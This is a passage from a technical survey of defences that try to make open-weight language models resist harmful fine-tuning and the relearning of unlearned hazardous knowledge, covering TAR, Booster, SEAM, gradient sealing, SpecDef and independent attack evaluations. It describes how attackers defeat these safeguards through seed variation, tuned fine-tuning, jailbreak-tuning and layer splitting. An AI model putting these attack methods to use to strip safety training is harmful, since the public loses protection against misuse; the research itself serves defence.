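Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, whose tests of direction removal on toxic language came up earlier, ran them to evaluate a defence called representation erasure-based preference optimisation (REPO). Each training example consists of a prompt with one harmless continuation and one toxic one. A small classifier reads the model's activations token by token at the last layer and learns to tell the two apart, while the model learns to make that impossible. In one formula,

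$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\psi}\ \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\theta,\psi)\Big]$$

where $\psi$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is its error, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have drifted from the original's. The opponent in this min-max problem is a classifier, not a perturbation. If the last layer's activations for a toxic continuation match those for the harmless one, the model gives the same scores to the next word in both cases and has no reason to continue in a toxic way.

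The experiments used GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B. On GPT-2 Small, REPO lowered the toxicity score on toxic examples to 0.096, compared with 0.139 for NPO, 0.151 for DPO and 0.153 for RMU. The relearning attacks fine-tuned the models on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that REPO withstood these attacks and an adapted GCG search better than existing methods, while largely preserving the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text. They also found that REPO changed neurons associated with toxicity deep in the network, although the classifier reads only the last layer.

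REPO may be difficult to apply to hazardous biology. A toxic sentence usually has a polite counterpart, but it is less clear what should replace a correct answer about virology. A refusal would be easy to supply, but would make the method similar to refusal training. A classifier's failure to find a difference also does not show that none exists. The logit lens, for example, missed knowledge in the RMU model that direction removal then recovered.

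## Defences that plan for the attacker's fine-tuning

The defences in the previous section make unlearning survive small changes to a model's weights, but an attacker who keeps training can make large ones. Some developers therefore account for the attacker's fine-tuning in their training objective. They must commit to a defence before release, and the attacker then chooses the data, optimiser and length of training.

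A useful attack must make the model harmful and leave it capable. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by which of these conditions they try to prevent. Twelve, including sharpness-aware unlearning, aim to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. The other three let it proceed but aim to make it ruin the model. Several of the fifteen protect refusals rather than remove knowledge, but developers could use similar training to protect unlearning.

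Several of these defences simulate an attack during training. In a general form given by Zloczower and colleagues, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights the developer will release and $\theta'$ the weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, and $R$ penalises the attacked model for behaviour the developer doesn't want. This formula can serve either aim, depending on the choice of $R$.

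### MLAC and TAR: training against simulated attacks

Henderson and colleagues proposed an early defence of this kind, MLAC, in 2023 for BERT-style models, which are smaller than today's chat models and don't write text word by word. Meta-learning normally looks for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. MLAC adapts this method to find weights from which the model learns a harmful task badly. During training, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on that task and adjusts the original so that the copy's prediction error stays high.

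Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to large language models with a method called TAR. It works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. It doesn't need to resist tampering yet.
2. Sample a simulated attack from a set of fine-tuning procedures.
3. Run several steps of that attack on a copy of the current model.
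4. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, and compute the gradient that would make it safer. Do this for several attacks and average the gradients.
5. Compute the gradient of a retain loss on ordinary text, using the model that has not been attacked.
6. Update that model's weights with both gradients, discard the copies, and return to step 2.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x) + \lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

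where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss from step 4 and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The retain loss adds the model's prediction error on ordinary text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, to the distance between its activations $h_\theta$ and those of the model from step 1, $h_{\theta_0}$.

The defence's success depends heavily on how step 4 measures safety. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried raising the attacker's prediction error, as MLAC does. The model learned to make the error explode during the first few attack steps, but it was low again at later steps. For hazardous knowledge they therefore maximised entropy instead, which trains the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible next words. Entropy has an upper limit, so this part of the objective can't grow without limit as prediction error can. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually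 failed throughout its run. To protect refusals, they used the DPO loss.

TAR also relies on an approximation in step 4. To update the released weights correctly, the developer has to know how changing them would change the weights at the end of the attack. For an attack of one step, $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, the exact derivative of $\theta'$ with respect to $\theta$ is $I - \eta H$, where $\ell$ is the attacker's loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. For an attack of many steps, the derivative is a product of such matrices, one for each step. TAR replaces this product with $I$, as though any change to the released weights changed the final weights by the same amount. This avoids computing second derivatives, which would take a lot of compute, but it ignores how the attacker's steps would change if they started from different weights.

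Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data. They compared TAR with 12 other safeguards on the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. After the attacks, TAR kept accuracy on these questions much lower than safeguards that preserved a similar MMLU score, and it withstood fine-tuning runs of hundreds of steps. Some of the 26 attacks were included because they had broken earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to develop a defence, but it means the final version had been improved against part of its own test. The threat model covers only fine-tuning with limited computing power, for example 500 steps, and excludes jailbreak prompts.

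The simulated attacks take up most of the computing time. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own TAR models with 750 updates and 4 to 16 attack steps in each simulation. Even one simulated attack per update would require 3,000 to 12,000 attack steps, in addition to the gradients for the updates themselves.

The loss of ability is harder to see in the original results for hazardous knowledge, because MMLU only tests multiple-choice answers. Che and colleagues found that their TAR model had lost basic fluency. Kuo and colleagues found a different side effect when they used TAR to protect refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, their TAR model gave harmful replies to 29% of HarmBench requests, compared with 7% for the starting model. The rate fell slightly on two other sets of harmful requests.

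### Booster: simulating a single step

Booster, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, shortens the simulated attack to one step. It penalises the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, meaning the model's prediction error on harmful replies. Write $\ell_h$ for this loss and $g_h$ for its gradient. In simplified form, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\big[\ell_h(\theta) - \ell_h(\theta - \eta\,g_h)\big]$$

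To a first approximation, the bracket equals $\eta\lVert g_h\rVert^2$, so Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. If it reduces the length of the gradient from 5 to 0.5, the attacker's first step lowers the harmful loss by about a hundredth as much as before.

Booster should need much less computation than TAR. If the developer ignores second derivatives, as TAR does, each Booster update takes two gradients of the harmful loss and one of the alignment loss. A TAR update with one simulated attack of 16 steps takes about 18 gradients. The drawback is that the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the slope a hundred steps away. Zloczower and colleagues illustrate this with a plateau in the harmful loss, where an attack makes little progress until it reaches the edge.

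### SEAM: opposing gradients

The self-destructing language model (SEAM), from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage everything else the model can do. As Kuo and colleagues present it, the developer minimises

$$-\log \ell_h(\theta) + \cos(g_h,\ g_u) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)$$

where $g_u$ is the gradient of the useful loss, the prediction error on ordinary replies, and $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$ is the prediction error on refusals. The first term makes harmful replies less probable. The logarithm weakens its push as the harmful loss grows, which should help avoid the collapse that plain gradient ascent causes. The cosine is smallest, at −1, when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

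Suppose a model has only two weights, and that before the defence the gradient of the harmful loss is $g_h = (3, 4)$ and the gradient of the useful loss is $g_u = (4, 3)$. Their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. An attacker subtracts $0.01 g_h$ from the weights. To a first approximation, this lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the useful loss by 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) = 0.24, so the attack also improves the model's ordinary replies. Suppose that after training with SEAM, $g_u = (-4, -3)$, which makes the cosine −0.96. The same step still lowers the harmful loss by 0.25 but raises the useful loss by 0.24.

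The cosine ignores the length of the gradients. If $g_u$ were (−0.04, −0.03), the cosine would still be −0.96, but the step would raise the useful loss by only 0.0024. Training on ordinary text makes the useful gradient short, so a very capable model may satisfy this term even if the attacker's steps raise the useful loss only slightly, at least at first.

An attacker may also be able to lower both losses by mixing ordinary text into the harmful data. In the example, the two gradients add to (3, 4) + (−4, −3) = (−1, 1), and a step against this sum with step size 0.01 lowers each loss by 0.01. The harmful loss falls by only one twenty-fifth as much as before, so the defence would slow such an attacker without stopping them. A step that lowers both losses exists unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

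SEAM doesn't simulate an attack, but it changes the angle between two gradients, which involves second derivatives. Calculating these exactly for a large model takes a lot of compute. A developer can approximate them by comparing gradients at nearby weights, though this takes extra backward passes. Kuo and colleagues trained their SEAM models for 2,000 steps and report that SEAM and TAR generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. SEAM may have this effect because its objective doesn't directly reward good ordinary replies. It relies on training with refusals to keep the model useful, which SEAM's developers found more effective at keeping the model's representations of harmful prompts stable.

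### CTRAP and SDD: two other ways to ruin an attacked model

CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, like Booster, but trains the resulting model to fail. In the notation used for Booster, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{error}}(\theta - \eta\,g_h)$$

where $\ell_{\text{error}}$ is low when the model answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. The released model should hold a normal conversation, while the model one harmful step away should repeat the error token whatever the user says. The computing cost per update should be close to Booster's. The objective controls the model's behaviour only after the simulated step, so the collapse may not occur if the attacker's data pushes the weights in a different direction.

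SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent, harmless replies about something else, so a request for dangerous instructions might get a paragraph on gardening. It is designed so that anyone who later trains the model to give harmful answers that address the prompt will also damage its general ability to follow instructions. SDD needs only ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and replies, with no simulated attack, so it takes fewer resources to apply than the other defences in this section.

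The reason SDD should work is less obvious. The attacker's data trains the model to answer the question it was asked, which is a large part of following instructions. SDD's training objective also has no term for whether an attack damages general ability, whereas those of SEAM and CTRAP do.

All three defences also share a practical weakness. An attacker whose fine-tuning ruins the model loses the time and computing power spent on that run, but can start again from the original download with different data or a smaller learning rate. The defence therefore has to withstand every fine-tuning run the attacker is willing to carry out.

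### Gradient sealing: blocking knowledge the model does not have yet

Unlearning normally starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a method meant to stop anyone from later adding such knowledge to a model that doesn't have it.

They first tested whether existing unlearning methods could stop a model from learning facts through later fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on 180 of the invented authors in TOFU and kept 20 authors out. They then applied unlearning with some facts about those 20 authors and fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same people. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly when given everything before it. The model could still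 learn answers that unlearning had made improbable. Fine-tuning raised extraction strength from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU.

Gradient sealing tries to block the learning itself. In Llama and Qwen models, each feed-forward layer contains thousands of gates. A gate computes a number $u = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ from its weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the layer's input $\mathbf{h}$, then passes it through a function $\phi$, called SiLU, which is close to zero for very negative $u$. During fine-tuning, the gradient for the gate's weights is

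$$c\,\phi'(u)\,\mathbf{h}$$

where $c$ collects everything that comes from the rest of the network. The slope $\phi'(u)$ is 0.5 at $u = 0$, about −0.05 at $u = -4$ and about −0.001 at $u = -9$. A gate with a very negative $u$ therefore barely learns.

The method has three stages. The developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample from the forbidden subject. They compare the copy with the original, and select the gates whose $u$ rose most, within a few layers. Finally, they discard the copy and train the original model with the loss

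$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(u - \tau)^2\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a negative threshold and the average covers the selected gates and the forbidden text. This loss pushes each selected gate below the threshold and stops once it is there. Two further terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve performance on ordinary text.

Before building the defence, Li and colleagues ran an experiment that suggests how much protection to expect from it. They selected the 10% of channels in each layer that had changed most in the disposable copy, and blocked all learning through them during an attack. This reduced the attacker's gain by only 24%, because most of the gain came through other parts of the model. The researchers kept the selected channels blocked throughout the attack, which a developer can't do after release.

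In the main test, the model had to resist learning about the 20 authors. The table gives extraction strength, as a percentage, after five passes of fine-tuning. The developer trained the defence either on the same facts the attacker used or on different facts about the same authors.

| Model | No defence | Sealed with different facts | Sealed with the attacker's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
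| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The middle column is the realistic case, because a developer can't know which texts an attacker will use. In this case, the defence helped somewhat on four models but gave no useful protection on the other two, including the largest. Sealing worked much better when the developer had the attacker's facts, but NPO with sharpness-aware training also did much better and scored lower than sealing on four of the six models.

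Li and colleagues also report the highest score the attacker reached while the model kept at least 90% of its general usefulness. On Llama-3.1-8B, with different facts, this score was 53.7 without a defence and 86.2 with sealing. The undefended model probably lost its usefulness earlier in the attack, which would exclude its later scores. Even so, an attacker who wanted a working model would have done better with the sealed model.

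They also tested the defence on hazardous knowledge that Zephyr-7B already had. After 125 steps of relearning, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, and the undefended model scored 65.4%. Plain RMU scored 34.8%, and its difference from the sealed model is smaller than the benchmark's sampling error. Łucki and colleagues brought an RMU version of the same model back to 61.6% with ten texts of general biology, so an attack that leaves RMU at 34.8% is too weak to show much about any defence.

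In Qwen3.5-2B, the seal is only partial and wears off during the attack. On the attacker's text, the average size of the slope at the selected gates fell from 0.400 to 0.308 after sealing, then rose to 0.374 after ten passes of the attack. Only about 3% of the values were below the threshold at release. The sealing loss still helped a little. At the end of the attack, extraction strength was 5.4% for the model trained with it, 5.8% for the model trained without it, and 6.9% for the model with no defence.

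Every result comes from a single run, and the settings for the internal measurements came from trials on the attacker's data. The method also assumes that the model learns from the developer's sample and the attacker's data through the same gates. That is plausible for facts about the same 20 authors but less certain for a subject as broad as virology.

Gradient sealing takes fairly little compute. It avoids second derivatives, and in the supplementary TOFU experiments it took 100 updates on the disposable copy and 130 on the model itself. The developers adjusted every method in the main comparison so that the released model kept at least 95% of its usefulness. Sealed models could still learn harmless material. After two passes over economics text, three of them had a prediction error within 0.005 of the undefended versions.

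### Spectral deformation: making all training unstable

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to make fine-tuning fail whatever data the attacker uses. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), makes the loss extremely steep in a few directions, so that a training step of ordinary size wrecks the model. Sharpness-aware unlearning, by contrast, flattens the loss.

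Steepness slows training because it forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate. Suppose a loss has curvature 10,000 along one weight and 1 along another. Gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta c$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ the curvature. With an ordinary learning rate of 0.1, the distance along the steep weight grows 999-fold each step. To prevent this, the attacker has to lower the learning rate below 0.0002. At 0.0001, the steep weight reaches its minimum in one step, but the other weight moves only about 10% of the way in 1,000 steps. If the learning rate has to be lower still, the updates become too small to have any numerical effect.

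A developer can create this steepness without changing what the model does. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a single weight, $w = 2$, the developer can replace it with two layers whose weights are $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.002$, so that $ab$ is still 2. If the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is $G$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\eta G$ in the original layer. The same step changes the product $ab$ by about $-\eta G(a^2 + b^2)$, which is about a million times as much.

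SpecDef does this with whole weight matrices. It uses singular value decomposition to write a matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ lists how strongly the matrix stretches its input in each direction. It multiplies the largest of these stretches, the singular values, by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts a second layer that cancels the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least

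$$q\, s_{\text{before}}\, s_{\text{max}}\, s_{\text{after}}$$

Here $s_{\text{max}}$ is the largest singular value of the deformed matrix. The second derivative multiplies that matrix on either side by other parts of the network, whose singular values include $s_{\text{before}}$ and $s_{\text{after}}$. The number $q$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the deformed matrix and those two parts line up. If none of the other factors is zero, the developer can raise this minimum as far as they like by raising $s_{\text{max}}$. In the best general guarantee for gradient methods, the number of steps grows with the square root of the curvature. That guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't prove that training on any particular loss will be slow, so the case for SpecDef rests partly on experiments.

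The defence was tested on Llama-3.1-8B by deforming five randomly chosen layers. One attack fine-tuned a version that had unlearned hazardous biology, and the other trained the model to give harmful replies. A run ended when the attacker's score passed 60% or when the model's perplexity doubled, at which point the model was counted as broken. The table shows averages over three runs at the lowest of five learning rates.

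| Factor $\alpha$ | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Steps | Runs that broke | Harmful replies | Steps | Runs that broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 62% | 120 | none | 62% | 293 | none |
| 1,000 | 42% | 176 | some | 67% | 33 | some |
| 10,000 | 20% | 13 | all | 62% | 13 | some |
| 1,000,000 | 22% | 10 | all | 4% | 10 | all |

With a large enough factor, every run broke the model almost immediately. This also happened at the four higher learning rates, usually with smaller factors. In practice, SpecDef therefore behaves more like a self-destructing defence than one that slows learning. Rosati and colleagues also ran the biology attack on ten earlier defences and report that none withstood it once they varied the learning rate. SpecDef held up against three optimisers designed to cope with steep losses, though it needed a factor of 100,000 to break every run with Muon, the best of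 the three.

A moderate factor can help the attacker. With $\alpha$ = 1,000, harmful fine-tuning ended after 33 steps on average instead of 293, with a higher score, because the gradients were larger but not large enough to make every run unstable. The effect is not specific to SpecDef. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling weights without changing a model's outputs can make an attack either faster or slower. A developer would therefore have to test the chosen factor against a range of attacks before release.

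SpecDef is by far the quickest of these defences to apply. Deforming ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took under 15 seconds, and it needs no training data. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU scores shifting by at most 0.6 points. However, the inserted layers make the model larger, and deforming every layer of a small model more than doubled its size. The biggest drawback is that the defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning by legitimate users.

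An informed attacker can also undo this defence. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying each deformed matrix by its neighbour restores the original layer. They also prove that hiding the inserted layers, if a developer found a way to do so, wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can split each layer into $k$ layers and reduce the largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With $M$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 3, it falls to 100. The model's size grows only in proportion to $k$, so the developer has to raise $M$ enormously to force the attacker to use a slightly larger model.

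Experiments confirmed that adding layers can undo the defence. With one deformed layer, a single added layer was enough to undo a deformation by a factor of 100,000, and three added layers undid a factor of a billion. When every layer of a 360-million-parameter model was deformed, undoing the defence made the model roughly four to ten times larger. In the slowest case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

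The proof makes fairly mild assumptions about the network and covers every defence that slows training by raising the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such defences can't protect against a skilled attacker, though they may stop customers from removing a safeguard by accident. For now, SpecDef prevents such accidents by stopping customers from fine-tuning the model at all, which removes one of the main reasons to release its weights.

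## Tests of hardened models by stronger attackers

The developer of an open-weight model commits to a defence before release, but an attacker can then try any number of attacks on the weights, including ones without fine-tuning, so only the most successful attack matters.

Write $a(\theta)$ for the model that results when someone applies attack $a$ to the released weights $\theta$, $H$ for how harmful a model is and $U$ for how useful it is. The worst case for the developer is

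$$\max_{a}\ H(a(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(a(\theta)) \ge u$$

where $u$ is the least ability the attacker will accept. Developers who test their own defence measure $H$ for a list of attacks they chose in advance, and the highest value on that list is only a lower bound on the maximum. They could train the defence against longer attacks, but as Zloczower and colleagues point out, the attacker decides how long to train after the developer has finished.

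### The same attack with another random seed

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined representation noising and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They attacked the models only by fine-tuning, the one threat that either defence is claimed to resist, and mostly tested cases that the original papers cover.

The original paper on representation noising reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the original model, code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result, so the original figure was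 accurate but described only one of the many runs an attacker could make.

If each attack run has a 20% chance of breaking a defence, a test with one run will usually show the defence holding. An attacker who makes five runs has a 67% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.8^5$), and one who makes twenty has a 99% chance.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the version meant to withhold hazardous biology, again with five seeds each, and found that changing the seed alone could make the defence fail. They also designed two new attacks with a different learning-rate schedule, one of which trained on the general-biology texts that TAR tries to preserve. Across the two defences, results also changed when they used another implementation of the same training procedure or slightly altered the prompt template for the test questions. The template plays no part in the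 attack, so some of the apparent resistance came from how the developers had asked the questions.

According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, in tests against 28 attacks. In the abstract they published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claim only "hundreds of steps". They also thank Qi and four other members of Qi's team for useful discussions, so the criticism may have helped narrow the claim.

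Qi and colleagues say that these defences may still require more effort from attackers in some cases, and that later versions could be more durable. Of the tests in this section, their reruns of TAR are the most relevant to unlearning because they measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, while the other experiments measured whether a model gives harmful replies.

### Hundreds of steps or thousands

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' claims with independent test results. Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, independent tests have supported claims of resistance to only several hundred training steps, even for methods designed to resist tampering. Models whose safeguards withstand more training tend to lose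 much of their general knowledge and fluency.

The comparison mixes training examples with training steps. Each step normally uses a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples make 1,250 steps in batches of 8, but only about 156 in batches of 64. Some claims of resistance to 10,000 examples may therefore be consistent with the independent tests. The disagreement between TAR's original claim and those tests is harder to explain this way, because that claim was in steps.

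Four months earlier, in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the limit lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". Neither estimate comes from a single experiment, and the number must depend on the model, defence and attack.

The difference between these estimates may not matter much in practice. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that raised the requirement from 200 steps to 2,000 would be a large technical advance, but almost anyone could still carry out the attack. The attacker's main difficulty might be finding suitable training data, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. It can't have been a large obstacle for unlearned biology, since ten texts on other parts of the subject were enough to undo RMU.

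Once one person carries out the attack, others can use the result. Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models, and in the talk Casper counted about 7,000 models there that their makers had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards.

### Four templates for fifteen defences

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each of the fifteen defences they surveyed is trained against a limited attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection once the weights are public. They reduce the fifteen training objectives to four templates.

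| Template | What the developer minimises | Attacker it assumes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\,\ell_c(\theta)$ | Makes only small changes to the weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta\,\ell_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | Relies on the features the model had when the developer trained the defence | Representation noising |
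| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | Follows a short simulated attack that ends at $\theta'$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | Can't separate harmful training from damage to ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD |

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, $\ell_h$ and $R$ are defined as in the previous section, and $\ell_c$ is the prediction error on ordinary tasks. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the defence allows for. The term $R_{\text{purge}}$ strips useful structure from the activations on harmful text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ ties progress on harmful text to damage elsewhere. Vaccine trains a model to refuse while perturbing its activations. Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) perturbs the weights and puts more emphasis on whichever group of safety examples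 the model currently handles worse.

Suppose a robust-basin defence covers every change to the weights of length 1 or less, and each fine-tuning step moves them by 0.01 in roughly the same direction. After about 100 steps, the attacker leaves the covered region, and the training objective gives no assurance that the safeguard will hold beyond it.

The argument means that resistance to a short attack is no reason to expect resistance to a long one. A defence may still hold outside the region it was trained for, since a model can behave well where nobody trained it to.

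### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested the prediction on six of the defences: Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each one to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. Each run took three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

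At 21 points in each run, they gave the model 1,000 other harmful requests and graded the replies with StrongREJECT, which automatically scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the request. They measured general ability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, and the undefended model ended at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

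The size of the increases is more informative than the count of 72, because a rise of 0.022 adds as much to the count as one of 0.520. Some defences did much better than others, and some attacks damaged the model. The table gives four of the runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013, rising to 0.393 | 0.451, rising to 0.537 |
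| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028, rising to 0.521 | 0.574, falling to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peak of 0.363, ending at 0.241 | 0.455, falling to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425, falling to 0.378 |

The attacker gained on both counts with Vaccine. CTRAP is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model, but Zephyr became fully harmful and lost only about seven points of ability. Qwen3 with VAA came closer to self-destruction, although VAA isn't designed to cause it. That model ended up scoring about as well as guessing, so the attacker would have had little use for it.

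VAA on Zephyr is the real exception, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every learning rate and checkpoint. But the defence had lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, and a less capable model writes less useful replies of every kind, including harmful ones. Lower ability can't be the whole explanation, because VAA on Qwen3 started with similar ability and still became fairly harmful. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the defence would survive a longer attack.

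They describe the defences as mostly delaying the attack, but their curves suggest the delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

Each run used a single random seed, which Qi and colleagues had shown to be risky. Here it mostly affects the ranking of the defences, since more seeds can't make a model safer once one has broken it. A more important limit is that none of the six defences came from the information-removal template, the closest to unlearning. The sharpness-aware method was originally meant to remove biology knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful replies. The study therefore shows how well refusals survive long training, but provides little evidence about removed facts.

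### Searching for the best attack settings

The attack in those 72 runs was deliberately simple. Apart from the learning rate, its settings were the same for every defence, so an attacker who tuned them might have done better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a toolkit that does this tuning automatically.

The study tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters against nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, a search program ran 40 trials with different settings. Among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the program kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. This is a practical version of the maximisation at the start of this section, with $u$ set to 90% of the model's original MMLU-Pro score.

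For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack was jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with jailbreak prompts, and one form of it gave the highest score on 14 models. That form averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 when all the weights were tuned and 0.81 with LoRA. Two of the nine attacks used only harmless training data, as an ordinary customer might, and these also made models more harmful.

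Without the limit on lost ability, the search made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model would comply with dangerous requests but probably answer them badly.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, such as TAR, representation rerouting or latent adversarial training. TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from formatting, because the TAR model often left out the letter of its chosen answer. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the content of the answers, the score rose only to 24%. The 10% limit was relative to this low starting point, so even a successful attack on TAR left the attacker with a weak model.

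How well TAR appears to perform depends on the grader. The main results used GPT-4o-mini with written criteria. Hossain and colleagues repeated the grading with a small model fine-tuned to imitate such scores. With this grader, the average score over malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. Averages make a defence look better than worst cases do, but a gap of 0.35 is still substantial. Zloczower and colleagues also used a fine-tuned grader, so their harmfulness figures aren't directly comparable with the main results.

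Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves to three models of about eight billion parameters, to check whether the defences had failed because their developers had released poor versions of them. With Booster, SDD and two others, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A variant of Vaccine lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, and attacks still made them harmful. These versions used the default settings from the original papers, which may not have suited the new models.

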